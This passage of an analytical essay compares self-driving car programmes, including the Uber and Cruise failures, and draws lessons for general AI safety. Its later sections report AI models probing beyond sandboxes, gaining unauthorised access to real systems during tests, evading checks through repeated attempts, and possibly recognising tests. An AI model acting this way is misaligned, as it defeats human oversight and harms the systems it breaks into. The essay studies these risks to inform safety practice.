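which is about five times Waymo's rate in San Francisco, where most of Cruise's crashes happened. The researchers considered the Cruise car a likely or possible main contributor in 9 of the 41, or 1.8 per million miles, compared with 10 of Waymo's 64, or 0.2 per million. Cruise's mileage is a round figure from the company, and 88% of its crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, so its cars may have worked in more crowded places. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Two companies can both have lidar, maps and limited areas and still differ greatly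 in how well their cars drive.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit also used lidar, radar and cameras, and its cars drove themselves only on routes it had mapped in advance. On 18 March 2018, one of them killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how several safeguards failed together.

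The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at around 45 miles an hour, or 66 feet a second. Under hard braking at 0.7 times the force of gravity, or 22.5 feet per second squared, a car at that speed stops in

66² / (2 × 22.5) ≈ 97 feet

so there was ample room. But the system classified her as a vehicle, then at other moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard at that point if braking could only soften the crash, and to rely on the operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

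Uber had removed other protections, including the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate how well the braking would have worked. Uber had a technical reason for switching it off, since the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands, but it didn't replace everything it had switched off.

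Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after a report of a violation. Those checks found 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

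The operator had completed three weeks of training and had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times. Google's 2013 freeway trial gave reason to expect her inattention, which counts against any plan that relies on people to catch a system's rare mistakes, including Tesla's supervised driving. But Uber's car had the sensors and maps associated with Waymo. Uber differed in how it managed the risk. After the crash, it restored the second operator, monitored operators in real time and left Volvo's braking on. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a self-driving truck company, in a deal announced in December 2020.

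### Wayve

The British company Wayve has come closest to testing end-to-end learning outside Tesla. Its early system learned to drive around the block from less than 40 hours of data that employees collected in Cambridge, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

Wayve's design has more explicit safety structure than the idea of a single network suggests. The Reuters journalist Norihiko Shirouzu reported in July 2026 that Wayve's network produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram, and an emergency reflex that can use additional sensors. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that the company can't just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and that the system has to be safe by design. Waymo's engineers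 could say much the same. It isn't clear whether Wayve's subsystem can block a path, as Waymo's validation layer can.

Wayve's sensors vary by vehicle. A test car that Driving Vision News (2026) tried had cameras and a front radar but no lidar on the roof. eWeek's *Uber's London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* describes dozens of Wayve cars in London with radar, lidar and cameras, and says they were mapping the city. That may just mean recording it, since Wayve says its system doesn't need maps made in advance. Wayve is therefore a test of end-to-end learning without HD maps, but not of driving with cameras alone. It also has no fleet of customers' cars like Tesla's.

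Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, including $1.2 billion in February 2026 from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis. According to Wayve (2026), its system drove in more than 500 cities in one year without first being trained for each one, and will reach consumer cars, with a driver supervising, from 2027. This is good evidence that the system can cope with unfamiliar streets, but it doesn't show how often a supervisor had to step in. Nissan plans to use the system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that the system is the most advanced available but hard to "peer into".

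Wayve's first paid rides began in London on 3 September 2026, through Uber. Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026) reported a fleet of fewer than 20 cars, and OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London* (2026) reported 15 licensed by the city a month earlier. All have a driver on board, and Wayve (2026) calls the rides "supervised".

*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the law requires the driver. Wayve and Uber licensed the cars as ordinary private-hire vehicles, whose drivers stay responsible for the journey. Britain had opened a permit scheme for driverless services in May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage. Nine years after Wayve's founding, its London service therefore had no driverless miles to compare with Waymo's or Tesla's,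 though the driver's presence doesn't show that Wayve's system is unready.

The Cruise crash supports one of Wayve's arguments. Vijay Badrinarayanan, its vice-president of AI, told Shirouzu that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations that are hard to predict. Few engineers would have planned for another vehicle throwing a person in front of the car. A learned system might not do better, because hardly any training clips show such an event. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop but would not call either approach safer.

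### Baidu, Zoox and Aurora

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go with lidar, HD maps and defined service areas. It reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, about the number of weekly paid rides Waymo had reported that April. Its newest car at the time cost less than $30,000, Tesla's target for the Cybercab. So a second company has reached a large scale with constrained deployment, and the strategy doesn't require a $100,000 car. Apollo Go is much weaker evidence on safety, because no outside study has compared its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, as the Insurance Institute did for Waymo.

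Amazon's Zoox uses methods like Waymo's and has a rich owner, but its service is much smaller. Its slower growth may reflect the long dispute over its pedal-free vehicle more than its driving system. Teoh and colleagues found 53 reported Zoox crashes up to the end of 2024, of which 10 (19%) were possibly police-reportable. Waymo's share was almost the same, at 18%, but these shares describe how serious the reported crashes were rather than how often they happened, which can't be calculated without mileage.

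Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, after completing a safety case for the route. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although it said the system didn't need one. Aurora's experience shows how much road type matters, because it started on freeways, which Waymo put off for years, and has little need to interpret crowded city crossings.

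### Eight companies and the confounds

The table sets the companies side by side. The entries for Cruise and Uber describe their systems at the time of their crashes.

| Company | Sensors | Maps | Model design | Release policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cameras, lidar, radar | HD map | A few large networks trained together, plus a validation layer | Driverless, area by area, after a safety review | 14 US cities; far fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
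| Tesla | Cameras | No HD map | One large network | Supervised in customers' cars; robotaxi monitors removed in stages | Driverless in several cities; safety record still short |
| Cruise | Cameras, lidar, radar | HD map | Separate parts, some of them learned | Driverless, area by area | Lost California permits in 2023; funding ended in 2024 |
| Uber | Cameras, lidar, radar | Mapped routes only | Separate parts | Tests with one operator | Killed a pedestrian in 2018; unit sold |
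| Wayve | Cameras and radar, sometimes lidar | No HD map | One network with a safety subsystem | Supervised, in many cities | Paid London rides with a driver on board |
| Baidu | Cameras, lidar, radar | HD map | Large learned model; few details public | Driverless, area by area | Large service in China; no comparable crash rate |
| Zoox | Cameras, lidar, radar | HD map | Separate parts, largely learned | Driverless, area by area | Small service; no usable mileage |
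| Aurora | Cameras, lidar, radar | HD map | Learned parts with fixed rules | Route by route, after a safety case | Driverless freight runs in Texas from 2025 |

Funding does not fully explain which of these companies succeeded. GM spent more than three times as much on Cruise as Wayve has raised in total, and Cruise failed. But Alphabet kept funding Waymo through years of small revenue. If it had stopped in 2019, Waymo would now look like an example of constrained deployment failing.

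Measured from when each company started, Tesla was not slower than Waymo. Google began in 2009, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years later. Cruise took eight years. Tesla took a little over nine, from fitting its first self-driving computers in late 2016 to carrying passengers without a monitor in January 2026. However, Tesla had better chips and neural networks to work with for most of that time.

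The companies also drive on different roads. San Francisco accounted for 78% of the police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but only 39% of those involving Waymo's. Baidu's cars drive in Chinese traffic, Aurora's trucks mostly on freeways, and Wayve's taxis on London's narrow streets. Not all of the companies publish their mileage, and even if they did, a ranking by crashes per mile would partly reflect where they drive.

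We also know more about management at Uber and Cruise than at Waymo or Tesla, because investigators went through Uber's and Cruise's records after a disaster at each company. Nobody outside Waymo or Tesla has published a comparable review of either company's internal messages. The detailed evidence doesn't show that Cruise was unusually badly run, since its rivals might look worse under the same scrutiny, though Waymo's low crash rate is some evidence that Waymo would not.

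The designs of Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have been converging, although Axios still separates Waymo from Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which develop end-to-end systems. A comparison made in 2026 therefore shows less contrast between the two strategies than one made in 2018 would have, and a company's early results may have little to do with its present design.

The survival of only some companies could mislead in either direction. Six of the eight used lidar and detailed maps, and both of the programmes that ended were among those six. If the two closures had fallen at random among the eight companies, the chance of both falling among the six would be

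(6/8) × (5/7) ≈ 0.54

so the pattern is no evidence against lidar and maps. Nor does the survival of Tesla and Wayve say much for end-to-end learning, since car sales support Tesla, and Wayve was still relying on human drivers in its taxis. Anyone who compared only today's successful services would make the opposite mistake, by leaving out Cruise and Uber and concluding that careful-looking designs rarely fail.

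### Which causal claims survive

Lidar, detailed maps and limited operating areas are not enough to make a self-driving programme safe. Cruise and Uber had all three, and their programmes were still unsafe. Tesla runs a driverless service without lidar or detailed maps, so neither is necessary for running one. It is still unclear whether a company can match Waymo's safety without them.

The claim that organisation matters has the best support, because investigators traced how it affected the outcomes. The safeguards that Uber had switched off or neglected would probably have saved the woman's life, and Volvo's simulations estimated the effect of one of them. Cruise's failure to mention the dragging was a main reason it lost the regulators' trust. It is less certain that candour would have saved Cruise's permits, because the dragging alone might have led to a suspension.

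The eight companies don't show whether scale or engineered assurance contributes more to safety. London may soon allow a better comparison. Waymo plans to operate there, and University of Georgia's *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer* also names Baidu as a rival. If Waymo, Wayve and Baidu all ran driverless cars on the same streets under the same permit scheme, and published their mileage, differences in road type, regulation and disclosure would largely disappear, though the companies would still differ in money, experience and management.

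A comparison within one company would remove those as well. The most informative one would measure what Waymo's validation layer adds to the network it checks. Each time the layer blocks a path, Waymo could replay the scene in closed-loop simulation, once with the blocked path and once with the path the car took instead. The cars, streets, staff and training data would be the same in both runs. If the blocked paths would have caused many crashes per million miles, a network trained at large scale still needs the check. If they would have caused almost none, and the number kept falling as the network grew, Tesla's case would be much stronger. Waymo probably already has the data, but it hasn't published how many paths the layer blocks or what would have happened if the cars had taken them.

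## What self-driving cars can teach about general AI

Tesla and Wayve borrowed part of their strategy from general AI. According to Understanding AI, they present themselves to investors as following AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Other people draw lessons for general AI from self-driving cars. General models have improved quickly, mainly through scale, and developers now let them act with less supervision. Driving is one of the few fields in which engineers have already spent many years trying to make a learned system dependable enough to run unsupervised.

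### Who makes the comparison

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, makes the most detailed argument. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the product was almost ready. He is now "very unimpressed by demos". A system that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and its engineers still have to reach 99%, then 99.9%, and so on. Karpathy thinks each nine takes about as much work as the last, and that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. He expects the same slow progress wherever mistakes can do serious harm, including much of software, where one error can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

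The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks put more weight on rare cases. Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well in situations close to their training data and fail unpredictably in others, and he sees this weakness in both driverless cars and chatbots. Brooks, who has published dated predictions about driverless cars since 2018, warns that people who watch a machine do something once are much too quick to expect it to do the same everywhere.

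Waymo's record suggests that rare driving situations delayed driverless taxis by years but did not make them impossible. Its driving is largely learned, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo also restricts where its cars operate and relies on several kinds of sensor and remote staff, so its success doesn't show that a neural network would be safe enough without these measures.

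Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA on safety, argued in a 2023 *IEEE Spectrum* essay on lessons for regulators that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, and that AI failures are hard to predict. Waymo's school-bus violations fit both points, since they began with a software release that the company's engineers had expected to be harmless.

Miller's essay on Waymo and Tesla ends with the political question of whether the public should accept robotaxis that are only as safe as people or insist on safer ones. The essay doesn't extend to general AI, and nobody has agreed on what "as safe as people" would mean for a general model.

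### The march of nines

Suppose an AI agent has a task of 100 steps, such as changing a program, testing it and installing it, and any mistake ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right with the same probability, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the task is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 at 99% reliability per step

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 at 99.9%

An agent that gets each step right 99.99% of the time would finish a 1,000-step task about 90% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability per step lets an agent attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

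This helps explain why steady progress can look sudden. In the October interview, Karpathy compared coding agents to schoolchildren. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates an "inflection point" to the next month, when, in his view, coding agents became really good. An agent that improved from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step would have gained just one more nine, as it had before, but its users would have seen it go from failing most 100-step tasks to finishing most of them.

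Karpathy's rule is also more hopeful than it sounds. If every nine costs the same amount of work, failures fall tenfold with each equal portion of effort. Collecting more data of the same kind gives much slower progress. By the power law from the study with Li Auto, which has an exponent of −0.188, cutting the error in a planned path tenfold would take

10^(1/0.188) ≈ 200,000 times as many clips

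The two rules don't strictly conflict, because path error isn't the same as a failure rate. But if each extra nine of reliability takes developers a constant amount of work, the gains must come from more than extra data, for example from better data selection, new network designs, simulation and added checks. Waymo has used all four, and Tesla has used the first three but has not disclosed a separate onboard checker.

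Tesla's history offers a rough test of Karpathy's rule. At his pace of two or three nines in five years, each nine takes 20 to 30 months. If one intervention in a hundred prevented a crash, Tesla's software in October 2024 had to become about 190 times more reliable to match human drivers. That is 2.3 nines, or four to six years of work. Tesla removed its first safety monitors 15 months later, and its driverless crash record so far is compatible with the human rate. The nines may have come faster than before, or fewer than one intervention in a hundred may have prevented a crash. Restricted areas and remote staff may also have supplied some of the improvement. The rule is a useful caution against reading too much into a good demonstration, but it can't predict when a system will be reliable enough.

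The arithmetic for agents also assumes that every mistake is final. A coding agent can often run a test, notice an error and undo it. An agent that is 99% reliable per step but repairs nine of every ten mistakes performs like one that is 99.9% reliable. A car can't undo a collision, and some software mistakes are just as final, such as sending customers' records to a stranger. The comparison with driving is much closer for those mistakes.

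Patel objected to the comparison because self-driving engineers spent years teaching cars to recognise objects and cope with slightly unfamiliar scenes, while general models now start with much of that ability. Moving a general model into a new field might therefore be like moving a finished robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. He added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but doubted that models start with that much ability.

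Waymo's experience partly supports Patel. The company uses a model trained with Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, and it expanded from 5 cities to 14 in about a year. But it has had trouble on freeways, which suggests that a system ready for the next city may not be ready for a different kind of road. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Patel, calling it unlikely that AI progress will stall soon. That may well be right, but progress in what models can do would not by itself show how reliably they do it.

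Cheap copies also multiply the opportunities for mistakes. Imagine a programmer who makes one catastrophic mistake in seven years, or about 14,000 working hours. If a company ran 10,000 agents that worked at the same speed and were exactly as careful, it would have a catastrophe every

14,000 / 10,000 = 1.4 hours

Replacing ten thousand human programmers with copies of an AI would not add to the risk if the humans would do no better per hour worked, and they would not. The added risk comes from work that nobody would have paid people to do, and from mistakes that all the copies share, as when seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on a single day.

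### From supervised work to acting alone

Waymo's "false summit" argument applies well to coding. When an assistant suggests a few lines and a programmer accepts or rejects them, the quality of the finished program depends on both. The program's quality therefore doesn't show how well the model would do if it worked alone for hours and the programmer looked only at the result.

A model that works alone for longer may also behave in new ways. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A newer model, which can pursue a goal through repeated attempts over a long time, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox, as it did in an internal test based on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Testing the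 earlier models in short sessions would not have revealed this problem.

Unsupervised performance is much easier to measure in coding than in driving, as long as the test environment really is closed. To find out how a car would have driven without its supervisor, engineers have to simulate the other drivers or take the risk on a real road. A software developer can give an agent a copy of a real program, leave it alone overnight and check the result, and can do this thousands of times without endangering anyone.

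Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The equivalent in driving would be a car set up for a crash test on a closed course that somebody accidentally let out onto a public street.

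Waymo also says that a driving system matures only when it has sole responsibility for the driving. Waymo could act on this belief because one driverless car can do only limited harm. An AI company can't safely remove human supervision to find out whether a very capable model would resist human control, since the first serious failure might be too large to recover from. But it can copy Waymo's gradual approach, in which a system moves from closed courses to roads with a supervisor, and only then to roads without one.

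### Learned models with independent checks

Waymo's cars show that a company can use large learned networks commercially and still have a separate system check what they propose. AI laboratories are building similar checks. After its persistent model misbehaved, OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, not just the latest one, and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases of misbehavior, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

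That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases. Waymo's school-bus repair also addressed a known fault, and one of the later violations had a different cause.

Checking a general model is also harder than checking a car's proposed path. Some checks are simple, such as blocking the model's access to the internet or refusing any payment above a set limit. But if an agent rewrites a thousand lines of a bank's software, a checker may need nearly as much skill as the agent to tell whether the new code contains a hidden weakness.

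A persistent model makes the difference greater. A car's network doesn't search for paths that its checker will fail to block. If an agent keeps looking for a way around a restriction, even a good check can fail. Suppose the check misses one attempt in 100, and the agent makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This is the same calculation as the march of nines, except that a longer task now favours the agent. It is also a good reason to monitor whole sessions, since 99 blocked attempts in one session should raise suspicion.

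Like a car's sensors, the checks must also have different weaknesses. When Anthropic searched for further incidents like the four above, it used Claude to review 9.2 million records of model activity that an earlier scan had flagged, far more than people could have read in a reasonable time. But a reviewer built from the same family of models may overlook the same things as the models it reviews. Waymo's Critic has the same weakness.

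### Safety cases and release reviews at the laboratories

OpenAI has adopted the language of engineered assurance. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has dealt with before.

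These safety cases would apply earlier than Waymo's release decision, because a model can do damage while its developers are training or testing it, whereas a car in the workshop can't run anyone over. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before its public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Thirty-five seconds is quick for stopping a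 large training run, but a check like Waymo's blocks a bad action before it happens.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision to accept or reject them, supervised by a board committee. Waymo also decides for itself when its system is ready, but in California it then needs state permits.

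Anthropic publishes something closer to a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden tendency to act against human wishes across many situations. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. Two of the four conclude only that such a tendency is "somewhat unlikely".

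Several weaker arguments can combine into a stronger one, as two moderately reliable sensors can make a very reliable pair, but only if they don't fail together. Suppose two sets of tests would each wrongly clear a dangerous model one time in five. If their errors are independent, both would clear it only one time in 25. But if the model passes both because it recognises that it is being tested, the chance stays at one in five, however many similar tests Anthropic adds. The *Risk Report* lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

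In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

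This is weaker reassurance than Waymo can offer. A car that can't go faster than walking pace is unlikely to kill anyone, but its safety record is little evidence that its brakes work, and becomes less relevant as soon as someone fits a bigger engine. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. When a safety argument depends on a model's limited ability, developers have to make the case again for each much stronger model.

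| | Waymo | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on use** | Only roads and weather that Waymo has checked | Tight limits in training; released models take requests on almost anything |
| **Checks on actions** | Validation layer can block a path | Sandboxes block some actions; monitors can pause a session |
| **Release decision** | Waymo's own safety framework, then permits in some states | The company's own review |
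| **Evidence from use** | Crashes and miles, by city | Incident reports and scans of model activity |
| **Outside review** | Researchers can use federal crash reports and Waymo's mileage | Invited evaluators see internal material, often subject to redaction |

### Exposure and outside scrutiny

Waymo's crash rate is meaningful because its crashes can be divided by a known number of miles, but general AI has no equivalent unit. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower. The rate fell because most of the added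 transcripts gave the models less opportunity to break into anything, not because the models had become safer. The same problem arises when Tesla's mileage mixes easy roads with hard ones, though the difference there is much smaller.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that talk of verifying safety claims is premature, because the laboratories' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra wants evaluators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy whatever works, scientists outside the industry could form their own judgement, and readers could tell which evaluators were careful and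 which were just friendly to the laboratories.

The Insurance Institute could disagree with Waymo about San Francisco because both the crash reports and the mileage were public. METR depended more on Anthropic's cooperation. For the October review, its staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement.

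Secrecy about how AI speeds up research is easier to justify than secrecy in Tesla's crash reports. Details of the research could help a competitor build a more dangerous model sooner, while a description of a car hitting a chain gives little away. But withholding those details still leaves outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

Outsiders can examine an AI company's published safety commitments more easily than its private evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They note that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. But a company can have an excellent written framework and still have models that behave badly, just as a self-driving company can meet the UL 4600 standard without proving that its car is safe.

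Outside reviewers also need some power to act on what they find. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR's October review, published a month later, suggests that these ties have not kept it from criticising Anthropic. The point about authority is harder to answer. California's motor vehicle department could take Waymo off the freeways within a week of the November incidents, but METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

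Some public bodies also rely on cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks AI has progressed faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI now supports compulsory national safety rules, along with California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Such rules would provide some of the authority that METR lacks. They could also suit a company already well placed to meet them, as Axios observed of Waymo's preferred standards.

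### Where the parallel fails

Driving is a narrow activity. Waymo can list the roads its cars may use and send a specialist to inspect them. The same general model may work on a bank's software and explain a patient's test results, and its developer can't list in advance everything people will ask of it. The comparison with driving fits much better when a company confines a model to one job. An agent allowed only to approve refunds below $50 has something like an operational design domain, and its owner can count its mistakes and compare them with those of the staff who used to do the work.

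Most harm from general models is also harder to count than harm from cars. A crash happens at a definite place and time and usually leaves damage that somebody reports. If a model gives a patient bad advice, the patient may become ill weeks later and never connect the two. A security flaw in code that an agent wrote may go unnoticed for years. The catastrophes that worry AI researchers most have not happened, so nobody can estimate their rate from experience. Waymo's researchers face a milder form of this problem when estimating deaths, but they at least know how often human drivers are in fatal crashes.

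For most of what a general model does, we have no human error rate to compare it with. Nobody records how many serious mistakes programmers make per thousand hours of work, or how often a friend's medical advice does harm. Without that baseline, even a perfect count of a model's mistakes would not show whether using it made people safer.

A general AI model can be easier to repair than a fleet of self-driving cars, or impossible to repair, depending on how it was released. Waymo needed twelve days to update its cars after the school-bus violations. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or replace it for every user much faster. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can keep a copy and go on using it, and the developer can't recall those copies.

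General models may also recognise tests, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 95% of cases and always behaves well when it does. Of 1,000 clean test results, only about 50 would then reveal how it acts when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in that state would be

3/50 = 6%, instead of 3/1,000 = 0.3%

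This is a pessimistic assumption, since a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation, which may have made them more willing to break into systems that turned out to be real.

Cars have behaved differently during tests too, but only because people programmed them to. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers had discovered the difference in emissions by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise study how a model behaves in real use, where there are fewer signs of a test, but by then the model can already do harm.
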